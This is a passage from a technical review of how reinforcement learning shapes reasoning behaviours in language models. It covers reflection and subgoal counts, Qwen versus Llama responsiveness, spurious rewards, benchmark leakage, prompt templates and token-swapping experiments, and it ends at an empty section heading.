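Backtracking is most useful when attempts are short and failure is easy to recognize, as in the arithmetic game Countdown. In a long proof or program, starting over takes a lot of computation, and the model may not discover a mistake until much later. Setting subgoals can then save a great deal of work.

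Suppose each step of a solution is correct 90% of the time, and a model retries until it succeeds. A model that sets checkable subgoals has to redo only the current part after a failure, while one that can check only the finished solution has to redo every step.

| Length of solution | Expected steps, checking only at the end | Expected steps with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1 | 3.3 (a subgoal at every step) |
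| 50 steps | About 9,700 | About 143 (a subgoal every 10 steps) |

Subgoals save less than one step on the short solution but reduce the work on the long one by a factor of almost 70. The calculation assumes that the model can tell, without extra work, whether it has reached each subgoal. This is often realistic for programs, where a test can check one function at a time, but less so for proofs, where a model may accept a false intermediate claim. The assumption fails for many Countdown puzzles, because the model can't tell whether an intermediate number is the right one until it reaches the target. Training on long programs should therefore reinforce subgoals more than training on Countdown does, but the evidence so far comes from different models and measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

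The same trained model can also behave differently on different tests. Kou and colleagues report that after RL, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 7.4 times per 1,000 tokens on AIME problems and 17.1 times on the much easier word problems of GSM8K. The rate was only 0.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, where their prompt included worked examples. The model may have copied the examples' plainer style. A count from one test with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often a model reflects in general.

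The table below lists the main results. "Share" means the share of responses that contain the behavior.

| Behavior | Model and task | Measure | Change during RL | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mathematics | Characters per correct response | 621 → 4,965 | Liu and colleagues |
| Longer responses | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Tokens per response | Fell, then rose, but never above the starting level | Yeo and colleagues |
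| Reflective words | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Count of ten words | Rose 5–7 times | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| "Wait" | OLMo-3-7B, MATH-500 | Per 1,000 tokens | 5.07 → 12.68 | Kou and colleagues |
| "Wait" | 17 of 18 runs from base models that lacked it, MATH-500 | Per 1,000 tokens | Stayed below 0.05 | Kou and colleagues |
| Verification and backtracking | Mistral-Small-24B, OlympiadBench | Share | Nearly 0% → about 50% | Zeng and colleagues |
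| Verification and backtracking | Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B, OlympiadBench | Share | Little change | Zeng and colleagues |
| Trying alternatives | Llama-3.1-8B with a length reward, mathematics | Count of "alternatively" | Fell | Yeo and colleagues |
| Subgoal setting | Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 1.5B, OlympiadBench | Share | Rose 4–5 times | Zeng and colleagues |
| Subgoal setting and backward chaining | Llama-3.2-3B primed with all four behaviors, Countdown | Occurrences per response | Fell | Gandhi and colleagues |
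| Variety of planning phrases | Qwen and Llama models, mathematics | Entropy | Rose, on Llama only after a turn | Wang and colleagues |
| Reflection, alternatives and subgoals | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, bug fixing and other tasks | Selected traces | Present after RL | Wei and colleagues |

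## Why some base models improve and others stall

In *OctoThinker* (2025), Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same mathematics problems, reward and GRPO settings. Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and its test scores rose substantially. Llama learned to open its responses with an empty answer box and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely rose, and they fell on GSM8K.

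Researchers have proposed five main explanations for differences like this one, and the explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Pretraining supplied the useful behaviors | Adding the right text to a stalled model's pretraining makes RL work |
| The model had already seen the test problems | Gains shrink or vanish on new problems |
| Training brings out an existing habit whatever the reward | Even random rewards help, but only if the habit is a good one |
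| The prompt format was hiding the model's ability | A better prompt gives much of the gain without training |
| The model produces too few correct answers to learn from | Easier problems or partial credit get training moving |

### Behaviors supplied by pretraining

Alibaba and Meta don't publish the pretraining text for Qwen and Llama, so outsiders can't look up how much checking or planning it contains. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on text they chose. Besides general mathematical text, they used up to three sets of solved problems with recognizable styles. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain Python solutions with different layouts, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in prose. They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K questions, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked which style each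 response used.

RL quickly amplified one style and suppressed the others. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets was writing almost entirely in the TinyGSM style before the end of its first pass through the questions. Its accuracy rose fastest over the same period. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model preserved some prose solutions, and final accuracy was similar.

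RL did not always favor the most common style or the most accurate one. One small model started with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and RL switched it to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new model started with a similar mix, and its TinyGSM responses were more accurate, but RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy dropped. In a one-billion-parameter model, RL settled on prose, although prose started out as the rarest style and TinyGSM was more accurate.

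The last two results could occur if a model improves faster at one style than another, a possibility the one-logit toy model leaves out. Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for the larger model, which has more capacity to answer correctly in prose.

Pretraining also affected how much the models gained. When Zhao and colleagues repeated TinyGSM more times in pretraining, the small models improved more during RL and finished with higher accuracy. Among the billion-parameter models, one pretrained with TinyGSM as its only set of solved problems went from 4.8% to 9.6% on MATH-500 with RL, while one pretrained on all three sets went from 33.4% to 43.8%. The 28.6-point gap between them before RL was much larger than either model's gain from RL.

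These experiments track styles of solution, which are easier to identify than checking or backtracking. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests for reflection directly, in OLMo-2 checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. The researchers gave the models reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured whether they could still solve the task. They consistently found reflection in these checkpoints, before any RL. But a model that can recover from a planted error may still rarely check its work unprompted, and RL can reinforce only the checks it makes.

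RL may be able to improve a base model on a kind of problem it rarely saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, generated arithmetic word problems in which the same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only on two-operation problems in another. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models couldn't transfer their skills to it. When it made up 1%, RL taught them to solve even its 20-operation problems. The threshold could be quite different for a large model or for a habit such as backtracking.

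### Retraining Llama

If Llama stalls because of its pretraining, further training on more suitable text should fix the problem. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this with mid-training, which continues pretraining on selected text before RL begins. In each of their first comparisons, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens.

Llama improved a great deal during RL when it had first been trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical web pages. When it had been trained on another such collection, FineMath-4plus, it improved only slightly and still produced empty boxes followed by repetition. Adding long reasoning traces to MegaMath-Web-Pro raised scores further but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in response length. The researchers controlled this by limiting responses to 2,048 tokens at first and raising the limit in two steps to 8,192.

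Test scores before RL were a poor predictor of scores after it. Versions of Llama with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of intermediate training scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token version did better afterward. The final recipe used 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion in one of three mixtures. Before RL, the original Llama scored 7.4% on MATH-500, the version trained on the mixture with short solutions scored 31.4%, and the version trained on the one with long reasoning traces scored 25.8%. After RL, the long-trace version outperformed those trained on the other two mixtures and performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

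Llama's original failure therefore came from something further training could change, not from a fixed limit of its design. It is less clear which part of the text mattered, because those 220 billion tokens taught the model mathematical facts and answer formats as well as reasoning habits, and some of the long traces came from DeepSeek's reasoning models. Gandhi and colleagues' comparison of behavior-rich and behavior-poor text isolates the effect of the habits better, though it used only one puzzle.

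Liu and colleagues had better results with FineMath than Wang, Zhou and colleagues did. RL barely improved the original Llama-3.2-3B, but it worked much better on a version further pretrained on FineMath, and on one that was also trained on questions joined to their answers. Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek's prompt format and a corrected version of GRPO, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a bare "Question" and "Answer" layout for their FineMath test. In a separate test, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that fuller instructions made response length grow much more smoothly. Their poor result with FineMath may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

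### Leaked test problems

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly as it appears in the test and then answered it correctly, with 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same opening with a different question.

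They repeated this on whole tests, giving each model the first 60% of every problem and counting exact completions:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Its sharp fall on newer tests is strong evidence that the older problems were in its training data. An appendix to the paper reports similar memorization in Qwen3, so moving to the newer family doesn't solve the problem.

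If test problems have leaked, almost any training could look effective, because the model may only have to learn to retrieve answers it already knows. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that this is why Qwen2.5-Math improves even when rewards are unrelated to sound reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested the idea on randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which could not have leaked. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain, and rewarding the worse answers quickly ruined its performance.

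But leakage can't explain the difference between Qwen and Llama on these new problems. With accurate rewards, Qwen's average score rose above its best score in 16 tries before training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average didn't rise above its own best score in 16 tries before training. Wu and colleagues accept that this suggests Qwen is better at math, but they don't think its ability explains its response to random rewards on MATH-500.

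The leakage explanation has the same difficulty with Countdown. A program can generate so many of these puzzles that memorizing particular answers helps a model little. Qwen may have read many worked solutions to similar puzzles, but then it would have learned a method from pretraining, which is the first explanation.

### Habits that almost any reward brings out

Random rewards were one of several replacements for the usual reward that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO under five rewards:

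| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference between model families to habits learned in pretraining. They most closely studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code without running it, which they call "code reasoning".

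| Model before RL | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when made to start with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

The accuracy columns alone could be misleading, because a model might write code mostly for easy problems. The last column avoids this problem by showing the effect of making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised accuracy for both Qwen2.5-Math models and lowered it for the two models whose code was already less accurate than their prose. It also lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which never wrote code on its own, by 21.6 points.

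With the coin-flip reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B eventually wrote code in up to 95.6% of its responses. With the correct reward, it also wrote code more often at first, but then less often as it got better at solving problems in prose. For Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 93.9% of the gain across the rewards that changed its approach came from problems where it switched from code to prose.

Code reasoning explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues rewarded responses for including an answer box only if they contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction improved MATH-500 scores as much as it had without the restriction. Shao and colleagues suggest that the model learned other useful habits, such as repeating itself less. Many of the wrong answers were also close to the right ones, so a response that earned the reward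 could still contain mostly good reasoning.

#### How a coin flip can favor a habit

A random reward should strengthen a habit as often as it weakens it. In the current version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, which GRPO uses to keep each update small. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% during a batch, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases. After a fall of more than 20%, it does the reverse.

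Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts with a probability of 85%. Its probability cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it to 102%, so it never reaches the point where only downward pushes apply. It can still fall far enough to receive only upward pushes. The same is true of any token that starts above about 83%. A token that starts at 50% can cross either limit, so it has no such advantage. Over many updates, the model's most confident choices become even more likely.

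Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways, and none reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps. Without clipping, accuracy could rise or fall depending on the random seed.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this account. In its experiments, clipping made a model's outputs more predictable, but greater predictability alone wasn't enough to improve accuracy. The paper proposes instead that random rewards do less harm to strong models, because the harm comes from rewarding a wrong response over a right one, and strong models give fewer wrong responses. It also reports gains where leakage isn't a factor.

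The effect depends partly on the model being trained, not only on the strength of the responses. In an experiment described in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 trained on exactly the same stored responses with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The prompts matter too. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts made a model's outputs less predictable and badly damaged its abilities. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, considers the cause of these gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

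### Prompt format

A prompt template is the fixed text placed around each question, such as instructions to reason first and put the answer in a box. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with several templates before any RL and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
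| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that Qwen2.5 models may have seen questions joined directly to answers during pretraining, which would make a question with no template their most familiar prompt. Llama and DeepSeek models needed a template to answer reliably instead of continuing the text.

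Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model by RL with each of three templates, but not with worked examples. Given suitable training questions, it reached about 40% with any of the templates. That is about 32 points above its score before RL with the DeepSeek-R1 template, but only about 7 points above its score before RL with the bare question. Most of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the DeepSeek-R1 template had suppressed.

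When the template suited the model poorly, RL also needed a wide range of questions to reach that level. With Qwen's own template, training on GSM8K's simple word problems gave the best result, nearly doubling accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that easy questions can be enough when RL only has to reinforce reasoning the model already does well.

The gain from coin-flip rewards is much less surprising when compared with the untrained model's accuracy without a template. Random rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 70.8% on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the untrained model by removing the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post from the *Spurious Rewards* project, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the task. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen's apparent improvement only brought it up to the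 accuracy it already had without a template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. They argue that RL should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. The coin-flip model beats the 61.6% that Liu and colleagues measured on MATH-500 with four examples, but it has almost no advantage over the untrained model given only the question.

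The format explanation for Qwen's gains is compatible with the others. Removing the template might help partly by making leaked answers easier to retrieve, because a bare question resembles the web pages where a model could have memorized the problem. It might also change how often the model writes code.

### Too few correct answers to learn from

GRPO provides no learning signal on a question if every sampled response is wrong. Llama-3.2-3B solved 7.4% of MATH-500 problems when shown worked examples. If it had a 7.4% chance of solving each question, a group of 16 responses would contain at least one correct answer 71% of the time. With a 1% chance, that would fall to 15%. A shortage of correct answers can therefore stop progress on the hardest questions, but it would only slow learning on typical ones.

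In controlled experiments, Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that the gains from RL depended on the difficulty of the training problems. They pretrained models on problems with 2–10 operations, then applied RL to problems of varying difficulty. RL on problems with 11–14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. RL on problems with 17–20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 tries, did not produce such gains. RL on problems the model had already mastered improved pass@1 but not pass@128.

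Partial credit can help when exactly correct answers are rare. Many of the arithmetic expressions in Wu and colleagues' test have long decimal answers, so a reward of 1 or 0 almost never came out as 1, and training became unstable. They replaced it with a score based on the distance between the model's answer *a* and the true answer *b*, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

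$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\varepsilon},\,1\right)$$

If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.5 scores about 0.75, and 110 scores 0.45. The model can then learn from the difference between two wrong answers.

A scarcity of correct answers at the start fits Llama's failure in mathematics reasonably well. It might also account for part of the benefit of intermediate training, which more than tripled Llama's starting accuracy. But the version trained on short solutions started with the highest accuracy and did not do best. Scarcity also can't explain the gap in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, where Qwen and Llama started with similarly low accuracy and finished far apart.

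### Llama models that do improve

Some Llama models do learn to check and backtrack. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. A program gave the main reward only if the final answer was correct. The model also got a smaller reward for writing more intermediate steps, whether or not the answer was right. Their general method, RLSP, can begin with fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, but several of their experiments skipped that stage.

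One problem was to find the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. A Llama trained only for correct answers overlooked several cases and answered 2/9. A Llama trained with an added length reward listed all ten possible endings, got the correct answer of 1/2, and confirmed it with two other methods. In a geometry problem, another response reached an impossible result at step 28, went back to look for the mistake, and finished at step 59. These are selected examples, and the first contains some padding because the model restates its answer several times.

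Ye and colleagues saw such behavior in every model they trained with the length reward, in both mathematics and programming. When they rewarded correctness alone, they saw it only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only in mathematics. A model can therefore be ready for this training in one subject but not in another, so a simple ranking of Qwen above Llama is incomplete.

An even smaller change, adding one worked example to the prompt, helped a stalled model improve on Countdown. Shreyas Sharma reports in a blog post that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stopped improving at a reward of about 0.4. Its responses were under two sentences long, and different versions of "think step by step" made no real difference. Sharma's example shows how to make 150 from 25, 3 and 75: (75 + 25) × 3 gives 300, which is too big, so the next attempt is 25 × 3 + 75, which works. With this example in the prompt, the same number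 of GRPO steps (256) brought the reward to about 0.8.

With the example in the prompt, responses were already about 13 sentences long before training began, so the example changed the model's behavior without changing its parameters. They grew to about 22 sentences by step 64 and ended at about 15. Llama could evidently make an attempt and reject it, but rarely did so with the original prompt. Some of the higher reward may come directly from having the example in the prompt, and Sharma describes only one run of each kind.

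Both cases involve instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning may have supplied some of the missing habits, as it may have in Qiu and colleagues' runs.

How well a model responds to RL depends on the particular model and how its developers trained it, so its family name is becoming a less reliable predictor. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, OLMo-2 improved substantially only when the rewards were correct. Its successor, OLMo-3-7B, already tended to write "wait" before RL and improved greatly in Kou and colleagues' comparison.

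### Separating the explanations

Three of the explanations are complementary. Pretraining determines which behaviors a model can produce, the prompt affects how often it produces them, and problem difficulty determines how often those behaviors lead to a correct answer. Sharma's example, the length reward and intermediate training could all work by making useful attempts more common before or during RL.

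Leakage and code reasoning mainly help explain why Qwen2.5-Math improves on older tests even with random rewards. Both may contribute, but experiments so far don't show how much each does. Random arithmetic problems can't distinguish them, because writing an expression in Python doesn't help a model that has to work out the result itself. Under either explanation, random rewards should therefore produce little gain on those problems. AIME 2025 is a better test because its problems are new and varied. Rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which favors leakage. But each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so the test is too small to rule out a modest benefit from code reasoning.

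A better experiment would take one base model with public pretraining data and continue its pretraining in four ways. Two versions would train on text rich in checking and backtracking, and two on equally difficult mathematics without those behaviors. Within each pair, one version would also train on a set of test problems with their solutions. The researchers would choose reinforcement learning questions that all four versions initially solved at the same rate. They would then train copies of each version with either correct or random rewards, using either a familiar or an unfamiliar prompt, and test them on the leaked problems and on new ones of the same kind.

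If the behaviors matter, the versions trained on text with checking and backtracking should gain more on new problems, even with equal starting accuracy. If the difference disappears once the success rates match, a shortage of correct answers is the better explanation. If leakage is responsible, random rewards should help only on the leaked problems, whereas a useful habit should help on new ones too. If format is responsible, most of the gain should disappear when it is measured against the model's score with its best prompt before reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues have compared behavior-rich and behavior-poor text, but only on Countdown, and without leaked problems, random rewards or a second prompt.

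## Whether the visible behaviors produce the gain in accuracy

A behavior can become more common during RL, and even appear mostly in correct responses, without causing the gain in accuracy. To show that a behavior is the cause, researchers have to add or remove it and see whether accuracy changes.

Visible reasoning behaviors are not reliably associated with correct answers. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) examines two small models that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy on AIME problems was lower when responses contained more words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Hard problems probably lead to both more reflection and more wrong answers, so reflection may not have lowered accuracy.

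### Borrowing the trained model's choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several explanations of the gain on the same model and problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics, then sampled 16 responses to each of 120 AIME problems from both the base model and the trained one. Average accuracy rose from 10.00% before RL to 19.32% after it, and uses of the word "Wait" rose from 0.3 to about 5.7 per response.

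Responses also doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, while the rate of "Wait" rose from about 0.09 to 0.88 per 1,000 tokens. Longer responses account for a factor of 2 in the 19-fold increase per response, and the model's greater tendency to write the word accounts for the other factor of about 9.5.

To find out which of the trained model's choices mattered, Zhang and colleagues had the two models write each response together:

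1. Both models read the same text so far, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. A program compares the two models' top choices.
3. If the top choices differ, the program writes the trained model's choice. If they match, it draws a token from the base model's probabilities as usual.
4. The program adds the token to the text that both models read, and repeats until the response ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

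This procedure reached 18.44% accuracy, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model. On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, one of them based on Llama-3.2-3B.

The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as many as the trained model's own, so even four percent is about 250 tokens per response. Each of those tokens changes what the base model writes next.

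The gain in accuracy from RL does not seem to come only from choosing unlikely tokens less often. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with power sampling, which needs no training and favors whole responses that already have a high probability under the base model. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% after RL. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain.

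### The opening word and the later choices

All 1,920 combined responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried forcing that word on the base model, and then tried several other simple rules:

| Change to the base model's responses | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.61% |
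| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74% |
| Use the trained model's top choice wherever the models disagree | 18.44% |
| Force "Wait" when a new section starts after a formula | 4.48% |
| Force "Wait" whenever it is among the five likeliest tokens | 6.25% |
| Force "Wait" after an "Alright" opening | 0.26% |
| Make "Re" (as in "Re-examining") more likely | About 8.5% |

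The single word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from RL, though some of that may be due to format. In 43% of the combined responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", so the base model's most likely output at that point was another chat label rather than the start of a solution. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs and the longer opening "Alright, I" performed worse.

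The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points, or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's own top choice at the same kind of position added only 1.5 points. Most of the later improvement therefore came from which tokens the trained model chose rather than from avoiding random draws.

These percentages don't divide the gain into separate causes. Zhang and colleagues measured the later choices only in responses that already began with "Alright", and got the 56% by subtraction. Without that opening, the later choices might have added more or less. The opening may also matter mainly because it leads to a style of writing in which the later choices work.

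### Forcing "Wait" by rule

Few of the borrowed tokens were signs of reflection. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 successful combined responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 tries. About three-quarters of the 9,099 borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. Openings, pauses such as "Wait" and the prefix "Re" made up 2.6%. The pauses and the prefix alone accounted for about five of the roughly 240 such tokens in an average response.

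Some of those five may matter a great deal. One problem is to count the pairs of integers (*x*, *y*) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The equation factors into two cases, with 51 and 67 solutions. After a combined response had added these to get 118, the base model's top choice was to start a new section, while the trained model's was "Wait". The response then checked whether the two cases overlapped, found that (0, 0) was in both, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model wrote most of that check, though on its own it had failed the problem 16 times, twice with the answer 118.

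Another response relied on the assumption that a rhombus had its diagonals along the coordinate axes. The trained model again supplied "Wait", and the assumption was correctly questioned, but the rest of the solution still used it and the final answer was wrong.

Inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model much less accurate, as the table shows. When the rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. But the rule probably applies more often in responses that are already going wrong, so the drop in overall accuracy, which the rule caused, is better evidence of harm.

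Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed rules like these. A section heading after a formula can mark an ordinary step forward, and forcing "Wait" there interrupts sound reasoning. The rules also insert the word where the base model would rarely write it, and a model may continue badly from unfamiliar text. The results therefore show that using "Wait" more often doesn't by itself improve accuracy, but a learned rule for placing the word might do better.

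### Sparse changes in a larger model

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-32B that also tested the reverse exchange. For two versions of the model trained by RL, it measured how much the trained model's probabilities differed from the base model's at each token of the trained model's responses. The difference was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the version trained with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% for the one trained with DAPO, a less restrictive variant of GRPO.

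They then swapped tokens only where the probabilities differed by more than a set amount:

| Trained version | Direction of swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens into base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens into trained responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens into base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
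| DAPO | Base model's tokens into trained responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

When Meng and colleagues put the base model's tokens back into the trained model's responses, the gain in accuracy disappeared. This is evidence that the gain depends on where the trained model's token choices differ from the base model's, even though a human reader would often consider the two tokens interchangeable. Accuracy changed gradually as more swaps were allowed, so no single choice was decisive.

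At the token positions where the trained and base models differed most, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with DAPO and more than 90% with SimpleRL. The tokens at these positions included reasoning terms, but also common words such as "the". If these token choices produce the gain in accuracy, counting checks and backtracks misses most of its cause.

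### Steering a base model toward a behavior

Borrowing tokens from the trained model can't show whether the base model has the necessary reasoning skills, because the trained model supplies some of the words. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) let the base model choose every word and only steered it toward a particular kind of reasoning.

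The researchers first used a trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they found a vector that makes that kind of sentence more likely when added to the base model's activations. They then combined the two models. The base model writes the response, but wherever the trained model would generate a different next token, a program finds the category that best fits the trained model's activations and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

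Steering four Qwen2.5 base models on only about 5–12% of tokens recovered, on average, about 76% of the accuracy gain of their RL-trained versions. With the largest pair, accuracy on MATH-500 was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the steered base model and 95.8% for the trained one. Venhoff and colleagues repeated the test on four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, and recovered only 11% of the gain on average. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new skills.

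They then replaced parts of the system with random choices in two of the RL pairs:

| Steering | Share of gain recovered, 1.5B and 32B models |
|---|---|
| Full system | About 77% for both |
| Right positions, random category | 20–28% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |
| Random vectors | −28% and −13% |

Where the vectors are applied and which kind of reasoning they induce both clearly matter. The claim that the model already had the skills before training is less secure. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to predict the trained model's next tokens, so the vectors may carry some of what that model learned. A small network, fitted in the same way, also set how strongly each vector was applied. The low figure for models trained by imitation may mean only that the method finds poor vectors for them, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

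### Checks that only confirm an answer

A check can improve accuracy directly only if it sometimes changes a wrong answer to a right one. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often that happens in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to find every proposed answer to the whole problem in each trace, and treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

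More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and those that corrected a wrong answer mostly made up less than 2% of the total. The text after the first proposed answer accounted for 17–48% of tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4–3.5 percentage points. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that in three open models, 84–89% of responses proposed only one distinct answer but repeated it five to nine times on average before stopping.

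Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after RL, and separated the gain in the first proposed answer from the gain due to later reflection:

| Model | Gain in first answers | Gain from later reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

Both models had learned to write long, reflective traces before RL began, so RL had less to add. A base model might show a different pattern. The definition of reflection also excludes any check made before the first complete answer. If the model in the integer-pairs example had checked for an overlap before adding 51 and 67, Kang and colleagues would have counted the result as a better first try. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about verification and backtracking before the first answer, where these behaviors are most useful in a long solution.

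Reflection after the first proposed answer still improves accuracy somewhat. When Kang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning off at that point, average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, with a drop of 5.8 points on AIME 2025. Some of that loss may have come from their detector stopping traces too early. A behavior can contribute to a model's accuracy in this way without accounting for much of the improvement during RL.

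Reflective text may also help as training material, even if the model rarely corrects itself. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on correct traces, varying the cutoff from the first proposed answer to the sixth while keeping the total number of tokens the same. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with the longest traces than with the shortest, and nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers. They suggest that reflective traces help by showing several routes to the same solution. Including more traces in which reflection corrected a mistake did not change accuracy or how often the models fixed their own mistakes.

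This makes the priming results on Countdown harder to interpret. The placeholder traces showed that length alone didn't explain them, but the examples of backtracking might have helped Llama partly by showing it more ways to attempt a puzzle.

### Banning reflective words

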